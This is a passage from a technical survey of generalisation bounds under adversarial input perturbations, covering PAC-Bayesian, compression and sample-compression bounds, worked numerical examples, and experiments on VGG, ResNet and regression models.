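The method also extends to other attacks and architectures. If the attacker can choose from an arbitrary set of altered inputs, the length of the longest input in that set replaces $B+\varepsilon$. For a residual network, which adds each layer's input to its output, $\lVert W_i\rVert_2+1$ replaces $\lVert W_i\rVert_2$. In a graph network, each layer also combines the features of neighbouring nodes, so the product also includes the spectral norm of the matrix that combines them. This norm can grow with the number of neighbours unless the network normalises the matrix.

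### A small network by hand

Consider a network with 100 inputs and three layers of 100 units. Each layer has spectral norm $s$ and squared Frobenius norm $10s^2$. Inputs have length at most 1, the $\ell_2$ budget is 0.1, the margin is 1, and there are 50,000 training examples. The proof permits weight noise with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_w=\frac{\gamma}{42\,k\,(B+\varepsilon)\,s^{k-1}\sqrt{h\ln(4kh)}} .$$

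For $s=1$, the noise standard deviation is about 0.00027. The weight vector has length $\sqrt{30}\approx5.5$, or about 20,000 noise standard deviations. The KL divergence is half the square of that number, about 204 million, and the slack is $4\sqrt{204{,}000{,}000/50{,}000}\approx256$.

The table gives the slack for other spectral norms and depths, with everything else unchanged.

| Layers | $s=1$ | $s=2$ | $s=3$ |
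|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 2,050 | 6,900 |
| 6 | 758 | 48,500 | 552,000 |
| 12 | 2,240 | 9.2 million | 1.2 billion |

Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten also multiplies every margin by ten and leaves the slack unchanged, so large weights are not harmful in themselves. The numbers in the table grow because the margin is held at 1 while the product increases. In a real network, typical inputs are not stretched by the maximum amount in every layer, so margins usually grow more slowly than the product.

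With the proof's constants, the bound is vacuous for every three-layer network of this width. For inputs of length 1, no margin can exceed $\sqrt2$ times the product of spectral norms, and the sum in $\Phi$ is at least 3. The slack is therefore at least 57 with 50,000 examples, however the network was trained, and it can fall below 1 only with more than 160 million.

The result still improves on the 2022 Rademacher bound, which gives about 3,800 for the network with $s=1$. That bound multiplies Frobenius norms, which are $\sqrt{10}$ times larger in each layer of this example.

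### Values for trained networks

Xiao, Sun and Luo evaluated the bounds for VGG-19 networks, a 19-layer image architecture, on three datasets.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without attack, ordinary training | 1.13% | 9.21% | 23.61% |
| Bound for clean inputs | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.34\times10^9$ | $3.41\times10^{11}$ |
| Gap under attack, adversarial training | 9.67% | 51.41% | 78.82% |
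| Bound for attacked inputs | $3.23\times10^4$ | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.66\times10^{13}$ |

Every value is vacuous by at least four orders of magnitude, and for CIFAR-10 the bound on the robust gap is about 100 billion times the measured gap. Xiao, Sun and Luo acknowledge this as their main limitation and note that norm-based bounds for clean inputs have the same problem.

Xiao, Sun and Luo also use the theorem to ask why robust generalisation is so much worse than ordinary generalisation. Earlier bounds contained extra terms for the attack that might have explained the difference. In the new bound, the attack appears explicitly only in $B+\varepsilon$. For pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $8/255$, it adds about 3% to this factor. They conclude that adversarial training probably harms generalisation by producing weights with a larger $\Phi$ relative to the margin.

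The measurements only partly support this explanation. The bound and the measured gap both increase from MNIST to CIFAR-100, and both are larger under attack. But the attack multiplies the measured gap by 8.6 on MNIST, 5.6 on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, whereas it multiplies the bound by 2.4, 45 and 49. The bound therefore ranks these six cases fairly well but wrongly predicts that the attack's relative effect grows from MNIST to CIFAR-100. Like the 2022 bound, it is also too loose to show what causes the gap.

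### Uniform convergence in PAC-Bayesian form

The proof uses a prior and a posterior, but neither appears in the final inequality, which holds for all weights at once. Its slack depends on the norms of the weights, the margin and the number of examples. Critics can fairly call it a uniform-convergence bound, like those from Rademacher complexity. Such a bound must hold for the worst network with the given norms and margin, even if training would never select that network. Nagarajan and Kolter's examples show that uniform convergence has limits even when only networks that training can produce are considered.

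The PAC-Bayesian bounds for Gibbs classifiers also hold for every posterior at once, so this property alone does not make a bound vacuous. The important difference is how each method measures the effect of noise. For a Gibbs classifier, the experimenter runs noisy networks on real examples and counts their errors. The proof for a fixed network requires the noise to be harmless on every possible input, which no sample can establish, so it uses the product of spectral norms. This product covers the worst case, in which the errors from all the layers reinforce one another as much as possible. Random noise rarely produces that case, and in the smoothed-vote experiments of Jin, Yi and Huang, networks tolerated far more noise than the corresponding theorem allowed.

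The objection does not invalidate the theorem, but it suggests that better estimates of the same norms will not be enough to produce useful bounds, as the small network above illustrates.

### Using the bounds to guide training

A quantity in a bound may be worth reducing even if the bound is vacuous. Farnia and colleagues cap the spectral norm of each layer by scaling down the weights of any layer that exceeds a chosen limit, so that its norm equals the limit. A convolutional layer applies one small filter across the whole image, so the filter's norm can be much smaller than the layer's. An earlier method normalised only the filters, and in one test with a target of 1.6 it left two layers with norms above 7. Farnia and colleagues instead estimate the norm of the whole operation.

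They tested the cap on 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method, and it improved test accuracy in most. For AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, test accuracy under the iterated $\ell_2$ attack rose from 50% to 62%. Training accuracy fell from 99% to 92%, so the gap between the two shrank from 49 points to 30.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization*, start from a form of the theorem without a square root, which is easier to minimise. Let $\hat L_\varepsilon(w)$ be the average worst-case training loss, $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance and $b$ a parameter that sets the weight of the KL term. Approximating the loss by a quadratic near the trained weights leads to the objective

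$$\hat L_\varepsilon(w)+\frac{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}{2b\sigma_0^2}+\frac{\sigma_0^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,\nabla^2\hat L_\varepsilon(w).$$

The Hessian $\nabla^2\hat L_\varepsilon$ describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Its trace adds up the curvature in all directions, and Gaussian noise raises a quadratic loss in proportion to this trace. The last term is therefore smaller at flat minima.

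Computing the trace for a whole network takes too much computation, so the penalty covers only the last layer. For adversarial training, that layer's trace is the squared length of the features entering the layer times the sum of $p_c(1-p_c)$ over the predicted class probabilities $p_c$, averaged over attacked examples. In a three-layer network trained on 500 two-dimensional points, this penalty reduced the full network's trace almost as much as penalising every layer did.

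On ImageNet, the penalty raised the robust accuracy of a large vision transformer from 44.1% to 48.8% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, it raised the same architecture's robust accuracy only from 60.8% to 61.7%. Another method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), reached 62.4% by training the network at the worst nearby setting of its weights. Most of the CIFAR-10 differences were within sampling error.

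*S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound of Xiao, Sun and Luo to noise that is correlated between weights. The slack then also depends on the spectral norms of the correlation matrices and the negative logarithm of their determinants. Jin and colleagues use these two quantities to justify a penalty that reduces correlations, which they estimate from the activations entering the last layer.

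The theory supports this penalty less directly than it seems to. Both quantities are smallest when the noise is uncorrelated, the case Xiao, Sun and Luo had already covered. Since the theorist can choose the noise in the proof, allowing correlations cannot tighten the guarantee, except in constants and logarithms.

The penalty nevertheless improved measured robustness. For an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 52.77% to 55.11% under 20-step PGD and from 47.1% to 48.3% under AutoAttack. The gap between training and test accuracy under PGD fell from 9.56 to 6.39 points. But a smaller generalisation gap does not guarantee a more robust network. A stronger penalty reduced the gap to 5.12 points but lowered AutoAttack accuracy to 46.5%, below the 47.1% reached without any penalty.

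| Penalty | Network and data | Attack | Robust accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norms (Farnia and colleagues) | AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Iterated gradient, $\ell_2$, 2.44 | 50% | 62% |
| Trace of the Hessian (Wang and colleagues) | ViT-L16, ImageNet | AutoAttack (two attacks), $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Weight correlations (Jin and colleagues) | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 47.1% | 48.3% |

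None of these gains came with an informative bound. Farnia and colleagues report that spectral normalisation made their margin-based bounds for attacked AlexNets tighter by a factor of about $10^5$. Reducing Xiao, Sun and Luo's CIFAR-10 value by the same factor would still leave it at about 600,000. Wang and colleagues and Jin and colleagues evaluate their methods by accuracy, and their penalties approximate only parts of the bounds.

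Hessian-based bounds may be more useful for fine-tuning, where the pretrained weights serve as the prior and training moves the network only a short distance from them. *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima* (2023) reports a Hessian-based bound similar in scale to the measured generalisation gaps, but in a setting without an attacker.

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, use a PAC-Bayesian bound to study robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while the training loss keeps improving. They treat the random variation in the weights from mini-batch training as the posterior and track how it changes. Along a direction with curvature $\lambda$, let $v$ be the variance of the weights and $\nu$ the variance of the gradient noise. For learning rate $\eta$ and momentum $\rho$, which controls how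 much of the previous step carries over, the steady state satisfies

$$\lambda v=\frac{\eta}{1-\rho}\cdot\frac{\nu}{2-\eta\lambda/(1+\rho)} .$$

One term in the bound is half the sum of $\lambda v$ over all directions. The formula requires $\lambda<2(1+\rho)/\eta$, because training is unstable in directions of higher curvature. With $\rho=0.9$, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$ and 380 at $\eta=0.01$, so lowering the learning rate lets training enter much sharper regions.

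Xu and Zhang trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100. Their estimate of this term fell at once, along with the robust test error. Over the next 50 epochs, the largest curvatures rose about fourfold and the gradient noise about twofold, and both the term and the robust test error increased. If the largest curvature started at its limit of 38, then under the formula the rise in curvature multiplies the term by 1.5 and the rise in noise multiplies it by 2.

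AWP kept curvature and noise lower later in training, but its training loss was higher, which Xu and Zhang interpret as a sign that it penalises some useful directions too heavily. Their estimates cover at most the 20 directions of greatest curvature and omit the bound's constants, so they help diagnose overfitting but do not certify a level of adversarial risk.

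## Bounds from compressing the network or the training set

A union bound over every setting of a million 32-bit weights is vacuous because there are too many possible networks. But a trained network may behave almost like one from a much smaller set, or a learner may be able to rebuild it from a few of its training examples. Compression bounds use these shorter descriptions instead of the full list of weights.

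### Replacing a network with a simpler one

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, developed this argument for clean inputs. Let $\mathcal G$ be a finite set of classifiers, fixed before anyone sees the training data. After training a network $f$, look for a member $g$ of $\mathcal G$ whose margin on each training example differs from $f$'s by at most $\gamma$. Wherever $g$ errs on the training data, $f$ has a margin of $\gamma$ or less, so the training error of $g$ is at most $\hat R_\gamma(f)$. The union bound holds for every member of $\mathcal G$ at once, and therefore

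$$R(g)\;\le\;\hat R_\gamma(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal G|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

If each member of $\mathcal G$ has $q$ adjustable parameters, each with $r$ possible values, then $\ln|\mathcal G|=q\ln r$. Arora and colleagues let each score change by up to $\gamma$. This can change a margin by up to $2\gamma$, so the inequality needs the stricter margin condition.

The choice of $g$ may depend on the training data, but the set $\mathcal G$ may not. $\mathcal G$ may depend on a "helper string" fixed in advance. If this string is the network's random initial weights, the compressed description needs to cover only how the weights changed during training. The helper string plays much the same role as the centre of a PAC-Bayesian prior.

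One way to compress a layer is to delete its small singular values, which lowers its rank. If the proof assumes that later layers magnify the resulting error as much as their spectral norms allow, it yields essentially the bound of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro. Arora and colleagues found that trained networks instead shrink random errors. When they injected noise 10% as long as the signal into the layers of a VGG-19 network trained on CIFAR-10, the noise faded rapidly as it passed through later layers. They therefore compress each layer by random projection, which makes the error resemble random noise. The algorithm draws random matrices of $+1$s and $-1$s in advance, stores only the inner product of the layer's weights with each, and rebuilds an approximate layer from these numbers.

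For the twelfth layer of VGG-19, their formula gives 22,735 effective parameters, compared with 2.4 million actual weights. For the sixth layer it gives 3.5 million, almost six times the layer's actual number of weights. The seven listed layers add up to 4.2 million effective parameters, or 84 for each training image, and this count omits constants, logarithms and a factor for depth. The bound is therefore still vacuous, although earlier bounds based on products of norms were $10^{15}$ or more on the same scale.

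The inequality bounds the error of $g$ but not the error of $f$, since the two networks may behave differently on new inputs. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) extended the guarantees to the original network, but only for the setting without an attacker.

### The adversarial version

Balda, Behboodi and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Risk Bounds for Neural Networks through Sparsity based Compression*, replace each margin with the lowest margin in the ball $B_\varepsilon(x)$. If the worst-case margins of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\gamma$ on every training example, the same proof gives, with probability at least $1-1/|\mathcal G|$,

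$$R_\varepsilon(g)\;\le\;\hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal G|}{m}} .$$

The left side again contains the compressed network, so the inequality gives no guarantee for $f$. To get the guarantee, a developer would have to construct the compressed network and deploy it instead.

A guarantee for the compressed classifier $g$ carries over to the original classifier $f$ if their worst-case margins are close at every possible input, not just on the training set. A compression tolerance of $\gamma/2$ is enough, because the worst-case margin of $g$ is then at most $\gamma/2$ wherever an attack breaks $f$, and the union bound also applies to that event. The sparsity-based methods below control the gap between the margins at every input, so their guarantees extend to $f$ with this change in tolerance.

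### Linear classifiers

Consider a linear classifier for two classes, with input coordinates between $-1$ and $1$ and weights satisfying $\lVert w\rVert_1\le1$. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker lowers the classifier's margin by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, so a compressed weight vector must preserve both the inner product $\langle w,x\rangle$ and the $\ell_1$ norm.

Balda and colleagues first try random sparsification. Keep each weight $w_i$ with probability

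$$p_i=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2\,|w_i|}{\alpha\gamma^2},$$

divide the kept weights by $p_i$, and set the others to zero. On average, this changes neither the inner product nor the $\ell_1$ norm. The variance of the worst-case margin is at most $\alpha\gamma^2$, so by Chebyshev's inequality the margin on any given input changes by more than $\gamma$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The expected number of non-zero weights is $(1+\varepsilon)^2/(\alpha\gamma^2)$, whatever the dimension.

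The method fails on a share $\alpha$ of the training examples, and this share must be added to the bound. Ignoring logarithms, the total slack is

$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{\alpha\gamma^2m}}+\alpha .$$

A smaller $\alpha$ means fewer failures but more weights to describe. Balda and colleagues balance the two terms by setting $\alpha=\big((1+\varepsilon)^2/(\gamma^2m)\big)^{1/3}$, so the slack shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$ instead of the usual $m^{-1/2}$. With $\gamma=0.5$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $m=60{,}000$, each term is about 0.043. Halving the slack takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times at the usual rate.

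Arora and colleagues had the same difficulty with linear classifiers in the non-adversarial setting and solved it by random projection, which preserves inner products on almost all inputs at once. This fails under an $\ell_\infty$ attack because the projection adds small errors to every coordinate of the weight vector. Suppose $d=3{,}072$ and the classifier uses a single pixel with weight 1. After projection onto 1,000 random directions, each of the other 3,071 weights is typically about 0.025 in absolute value instead of 0. These errors almost cancel in the inner product with a fixed input, but an attacker can exploit all of them. The $\ell_1$ norm rises from 1 to about 78, and an attack with $\varepsilon=8/255$ lowers the margin by about 2.4 instead of 0.03. Balda and colleagues consider it impossible for random projection to preserve both the inner products and the $\ell_1$ norm without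 further assumptions.

### Effective sparsity

Their additional assumption is that a few weights dominate. The effective sparsity of a vector is

$$\bar s(w)=\frac{\lVert w\rVert_{1/2}}{\lVert w\rVert_1}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sqrt{|w_i|}\big)^2}{\sum_i|w_i|} .$$

It equals $s$ for a vector with $s$ equal non-zero entries and lies between 1 and $d$. A vector with no zero entries can still have a small effective sparsity. If the $i$-th entry is $i^{-4}$, the numerator approaches $(\pi^2/6)^2$ and the denominator $\pi^4/90$ as the vector grows longer, so $\bar s$ approaches $90/36=2.5$. The effective sparsity stays small only if the entries decay quickly, as the following values show. The second dimension is that of a colour photograph with 224 by 224 pixels.

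| Entries of the vector | $\bar s$ for $d=3{,}072$ | $\bar s$ for $d=150{,}528$ |
|---|---|---|
| $i^{-4}$ | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $i^{-2}$ | 45 | 95 |
| $i^{-1}$ | 1,390 | 48,000 |
| Random Gaussian | 2,600 | 127,500 |
| All equal | 3,072 | 150,528 |

Compression now consists of keeping the $s$ largest weights and rounding them. Dropping the others changes the $\ell_1$ norm by at most $\bar s/(4s)$, so it changes the worst-case margin by at most $(1+\varepsilon)\bar s/(4s)$ at every input in the cube. With $s=(1+\varepsilon)\bar s/(2\gamma)$, this is half of the tolerance $\gamma$, and rounding to a grid of spacing $\gamma/(s(1+\varepsilon))$ uses at most the other half. No example fails, and Balda and colleagues obtain a slack of order

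$$\sqrt{\frac{(1+\varepsilon)\,\bar s}{\gamma m}}$$

up to logarithms. The attack increases the required sample size only by the factor $1+\varepsilon$, as long as the worst-case margin stays the same.

For weights proportional to $i^{-4}$, with $d=3{,}072$, $\gamma=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $m=60{,}000$, the rule keeps 14 weights. Counting every choice of 14 positions and every grid value gives $\ln|\mathcal G|\approx168$. With all constants included, the slack at 95% confidence is 0.038. Halving the tolerance increases the number of weights kept to 28 and the slack to 0.055, but the guarantee then covers the original classifier. These counts are conservative, because keeping only the two largest weights would meet the tolerance for dropped weights.

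The Rademacher bound for $\lVert w\rVert_1\le1$ gives a slack of about 0.37 in the same setting. It doesn't require sparsity, and its slack scales as $1/\gamma$, whereas that of the compression bound scales as $\sqrt{\bar s/\gamma}$, ignoring logarithms. The compression bound is therefore tighter when $\bar s$ is smaller than $1/\gamma$. The Rademacher bound is better for a classifier that spreads its weight evenly over thousands of pixels.

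### From vectors to layers

In a layer with weight matrix $W$, let each column contain the weights entering one unit. The norm $\lVert W\rVert_{1,\infty}$ is the largest $\ell_1$ norm of any column, and it limits how much the layer can magnify an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. Effective joint sparsity counts the units that matter:

$$\bar s_2(W)=\frac{\text{sum of the columns' } \ell_1\text{ norms}}{\text{largest of these norms}} .$$

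The effective sparsity of the columns, $\bar s_1$, counts the weights that matter within each unit. For a layer with $\lVert W\rVert_{1,\infty}=1$ and an error tolerance $\tau$, the compression algorithm of Balda and colleagues has three steps:

1. Keep the $3\bar s_2/\tau$ columns with the largest $\ell_1$ norms and set the rest to zero.
2. Within each remaining column, keep the $3\bar s_1/(4\tau)$ largest weights.
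3. Replace the result with the nearest matrix from a finite grid.

Each step changes the matrix by at most $\tau/3$. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 500 units, $\bar s_1=5$, $\bar s_2=10$ and $\tau=0.1$, the algorithm keeps 300 units with about 38 weights each, or roughly 11,000 of the 512,000 weights. If $\bar s_2$ were above 17, the first step would remove no units.

The proof then follows the compression errors through the network. It first rescales every layer to $\lVert W\rVert_{1,\infty}=1$, which is possible because multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by a positive constant multiplies all the scores by the same constant. A layer with norm 1 cannot magnify the errors it receives, so the errors from different layers only add up. The proof allows larger errors in layers with more effective parameters and keeps the total change in each score below $\gamma/2$. For a network with $k$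 layers, inputs in the unit cube and $\varepsilon<\gamma/4$, the result is

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat f)\;\le\;\hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f)+\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac km}\;\cdot\;\frac{1+\gamma/2-\varepsilon}{\gamma/2-2\varepsilon}\;\sum_{j=1}^k\sqrt{\bar s_1^{\,j}\,\bar s_2^{\,j}}\right),$$

where $\hat f$ is the compressed network and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Neither the input dimension nor the number of classes appears outside the logarithms, although the sparsity terms can grow with both.

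For three layers, $m=60{,}000$, $\gamma=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the first factor is 0.0071 and the second is 13. The slack is about 0.09 times the sum of the sparsity terms, so it is below 1 only if the sum is below 11. With random Gaussian weights, a network with 1,024 inputs and three layers of 500, 150 and 10 units has a sum of about 900 and a slack of more than 80. Training would have to reduce the sum more than 80-fold to make the bound non-vacuous, even if the hidden constants are ignored.

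### The margin condition

The rescaling also makes the margin hard to achieve. With inputs in the unit cube and layers of norm 1, clean scores lie between 0 and 1, so no clean margin exceeds 1. The networks in the theorem have no bias terms, so multiplying an input by $1-\varepsilon$ multiplies every score by $1-\varepsilon$. The attacker can always make this change because it moves no coordinate by more than $\varepsilon$, so the worst-case margin is at most $1-\varepsilon$.

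For $\varepsilon=0.2$, no training example can have a worst-case margin above 0.8, so in the example with $\gamma=1$ the training term $\hat R_{\varepsilon,\gamma}(f)$ is 1 for every network, and the bound is vacuous whatever the sparsity terms are. A smaller $\gamma$ does not help, because the theorem requires $\gamma>4\varepsilon=0.8$. In general, a non-vacuous bound needs $4\varepsilon<1-\varepsilon$, which means $\varepsilon<0.2$.

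Networks could meet the margin requirement at smaller budgets, but real ones probably rarely do. At $\varepsilon=8/255$, the worst-case margin must exceed 0.125. In the three-layer network with random weights, the scores after rescaling are about 0.0001, even for inputs at a corner of the cube, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel in every layer. Training aligns the weights with the data and raises the scores, but the gap to 0.125 is large. Deeper networks can lose signal in more layers. Arora and colleagues found values of $10^{15}$ and above for norm-based bounds on VGG-19, which suggests that its margins are tiny compared with the product of its layers' norms.

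Part of the condition comes from the method of proof. Balda and colleagues allow the original and compressed networks to receive different perturbations, which may be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart before the first layer. In 2022, Xiao, Fan and colleagues introduced a comparison for Rademacher complexity that avoids this difference by evaluating both networks at the same point of the ball. The errors then start from zero, and the requirement $\varepsilon<\gamma/4$ disappears. With $\gamma=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the slack would be about 0.04 times the sum of the sparsity terms. Some training examples could then have a large enough margin, but for typical weights both the margin and the sparsity terms would remain serious obstacles.

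### Does sparsity go with robustness?

Balda and colleagues tested their theory on MNIST with a network of the size used above. They trained it on clean images for the first half of the run and then introduced attacked images, gradually raising the attack budget from 0.05 to 0.2. They measured adversarial risk with ten-step PGD at a budget of 0.2. Ordinary training did not reduce the bound. Once adversarial training began, the bound and the measured risk both fell, and the effective sparsity and joint sparsity of the layers tended to fall with them.

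The experiment supports a correlation between the sparsity terms and adversarial risk. It doesn't show that the bound is numerically tight, since Balda and colleagues report no comparison of values, and at $\varepsilon=0.2$ the theorem's training term is 1 for every network. The correlation is also weak evidence of causation, because it comes from a single network and adversarial training may lower the risk and concentrate the weights through separate effects. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, also found that adversarial training tends to produce sparse, low-rank weight matrices.

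Experiments that change compressibility directly give different results. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained networks so that a few units or a few singular values dominated each layer. In a network with one hidden layer of 400 units, they held that layer's Frobenius norm fixed and increased a penalty that favours low rank. The network became easier to compress without losing clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions.

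For example, a layer with 100 singular values equal to 1 has a Frobenius norm of 10 and stretches no vector. If the same norm is spread equally over only four nonzero singular values, each equals 5, and the layer makes a perturbation along any of the corresponding directions five times as long. Barsbey and colleagues use this to derive an upper bound on the difference between adversarial and clean loss. When they varied the rank of the weight matrices in a network with two hidden layers, the correlation between the bound and the measured difference was 0.947. They found that low rank also reduced robustness in convolutional networks and vision transformers, even with adversarial training.

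The compression bound of Balda and colleagues limits the gap between training and test performance under attack, while Barsbey and colleagues bound the gap between clean and attacked performance on the same distribution. A sparse network can therefore have a small gap between training and test error under attack even when both errors are high.

The two theories also interact through the rescaling step. Suppose a layer of 100 similar units keeps its Frobenius norm but concentrates it in four units. The joint sparsity $\bar s_2$ falls from 100 to 4, so its square root falls by a factor of five. The largest $\ell_1$ norm of any unit rises by the same factor. If the network's scores stay the same, the rescaled margin $\gamma$ therefore becomes five times smaller. For small budgets, the slack is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\bar s_2}/\gamma$, so the two changes cancel, but the largest budget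 allowed by the condition $\varepsilon<\gamma/4$ is five times smaller. Sparsity tightens the bound only if the worst-case margin falls by a smaller factor than $\sqrt{\bar s_2}$ does, which may happen during adversarial training.

Earlier evidence on whether sparsity improves robustness was mixed. Barsbey and colleagues cite work in which it did, and a study by Feng and colleagues in which moderate sparsity helped but extreme sparsity hurt. When Barsbey and colleagues ran their own pruning tests on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a network trained to be compressible never matched the unpruned baseline, but it kept much more of its accuracy as they removed filters. For clean inputs, *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (2023) reports non-vacuous bounds in some settings, with priors learned from data.

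### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

Another kind of compression keeps the classifier and shortens the training set. Suppose a fixed rule can rebuild the trained classifier $f$ from only $t$ of its $m$ training examples. If $f$ withstands every attack on all $m$ examples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_\varepsilon(f)\;\le\;\frac{t\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-t} .$$

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove this by extending a classic argument to attacked inputs. For any fixed positions of the $t$ examples, the other $m-t$ examples played no part in building the classifier, so they act as a held-out set. If the adversarial risk exceeds $a$, the probability that the classifier withstands attacks on all of them is at most $(1-a)^{m-t}$. A union bound over the at most $m^t$ choices of positions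 completes the proof.

With $m=10{,}000$ and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.047 for $t=50$ and 0.49 for $t=500$. It applies to the classifier itself, and neither the input dimension nor the number of weights appears in it.

Montasser and colleagues use the bound to determine when robust learning is possible. A learner is proper if it must choose a classifier from a given class, and improper if it may return something outside the class, such as a majority vote. On clean inputs, a proper learner that chooses the classifier with the lowest training error succeeds whenever the class has finite VC dimension. But Montasser and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly.

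The core of their construction uses $3m$ points whose perturbation balls do not overlap, all with the correct label $+1$. Each classifier in the class outputs $+1$ everywhere except at one point in each of $m$ balls, and no two classifiers share any of these exceptional points. An attacker can make a classifier err in exactly those $m$ balls. The data are uniform over $2m$ of the original points, chosen so that one classifier in the class is robust on all of them. A learner that sees $m$ examples cannot tell which of the other points are among the $2m$. For some choice of the $2m$ points, its classifier has an adversarial risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, and the full construction extends this failure to every sample size.

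Every classifier in this class is wrong at some points, but no two are wrong at the same point. An improper learner can therefore use a majority vote of any three, which is correct everywhere.

### How many examples improper learning needs

Their general learner also uses majority votes. Let $v$ be the VC dimension of the class and $v^*$ its dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension after points and classifiers exchange roles. Suppose some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk. The learner trains robust classifiers on subsets of about $v$ training examples. For any weighting of the attacked versions of the training points, at least one of these classifiers errs on less than a third of the total weight. A boosting algorithm can therefore combine them into a vote that classifies every attacked version correctly. About $v^*$ well-chosen voters are enough to keep this property,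 so roughly $vv^*$ training examples determine the vote.

The compression bound then shows that an adversarial risk of at most $a$ requires no more than

$$m=O\!\left(\frac{v\,v^*}{a}\ln\frac{v\,v^*}{a}+\frac1a\ln\frac1\delta\right)$$

examples. The result holds for any set of perturbations, including infinite ones. If no classifier in the class has zero risk, a similar learner comes within $a$ of the best one, with $1/a^2$ in place of $1/a$ and further logarithms.

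The dual VC dimension can be almost as large as $2^{v+1}$, so the guaranteed sample size may be exponential in $v$. For linear classifiers, the VC and dual VC dimensions are both of order $d$, so their product is of order $d^2$, or about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 before constants. Cullina and colleagues' result on the VC dimension of linear classifiers under attack requires only order $d$ samples, so the general theorem is far from the best available bound in this case.

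The algorithm is also impractical, because it needs about $m^v$ runs of robust training, or $10^{30}$ runs for $v=10$ and $m=1{,}000$. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that it is impractical and offer the result as a reason to consider ensembles. They leave open whether any useful class of neural networks has a similar gap between proper and improper learning.

### Counting the examples that determine a model

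Some practical methods produce models that depend on only a few examples. In support vector regression, the model is a band around a function, and a prediction fails if the true value lies outside the band. Training minimises a combination of the band's width, the size of the weights and a penalty for points outside. Removing any one point well inside the band and retraining would give the same model.

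Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, use this property to bound adversarial risk. Here an attack succeeds if it can move a data point outside the band, and adversarial risk is the probability of drawing a point for which this is possible. Their adversarial complexity $s$ is the number of training examples that satisfy at least one of two conditions:

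- some permitted attack moves the example outside the band;
- the example, or one of the attacked copies of it used in training, lies exactly on the edge of the band.

The first condition measures training error under attack, and the second measures how closely the band was fitted to the data. Provided the training attacks are within the attacker's budget, the adversarial risk lies between two limits that depend only on $s$, $m$ and the chosen confidence. The upper limit is at most

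$$\frac sm+\frac{2\sqrt{s+1}}{m}\Big(\sqrt{\ln(s+1)}+4+\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}\Big)+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

and both limits approach $s/m$ as the sample grows. Solving a polynomial equation numerically gives much tighter values. For $s=24$, $m=500$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the formula gives 0.24 and the exact upper limit is 0.11.

The table shows their computed intervals at 99.99% confidence. The simulated data are 500 noisy points, and the attacker may move each within a small disk. The flight data are 1,350 lift measurements from a remotely piloted model aircraft during stalls, and the attack region is based on the variation between flights. Robust training requires the band to account for a few attacked copies of each example as well as the example itself.

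| Data | Training | Penalty for points outside | Half-width of band | $s$ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Ordinary | High | 0.377 | 24 | 0.016 to 0.11 |
| Simulated | Ordinary | Low | 0.200 | 67 | 0.072 to 0.22 |
| Simulated | Robust | High | 0.426 | 7 | 0 to 0.055 |
| Simulated | Robust | Low | 0.247 | 32 | 0.025 to 0.13 |
| Simulated | Robust, attacks 1.5 times too large | High | 0.460 | 4 | at most 0.044 |
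| Flight | Ordinary | High | 0.127 | 108 | 0.048 to 0.120 |
| Flight | Robust | High | 0.150 | 14 | 0.002 to 0.029 |

All seven upper limits are non-vacuous, and none required held-out test data. They are also competitive with simpler guarantees. For $t=4$ and $m=500$, the sample-compression bound gives 0.069 at this confidence, compared with 0.044 in the table. Hoeffding's inequality with 1,350 held-out examples would put the upper limit 0.058 above the measured error rate. For the ordinary flight model, the upper limit is only 0.04 above $s/m$, which is 0.08.

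The width of the band matters as much as the risk, because a wide enough band contains every attacked point but is useless as a prediction. On the flight data, robust training made the band 18% wider and lowered the upper limit on the risk by a factor of four.

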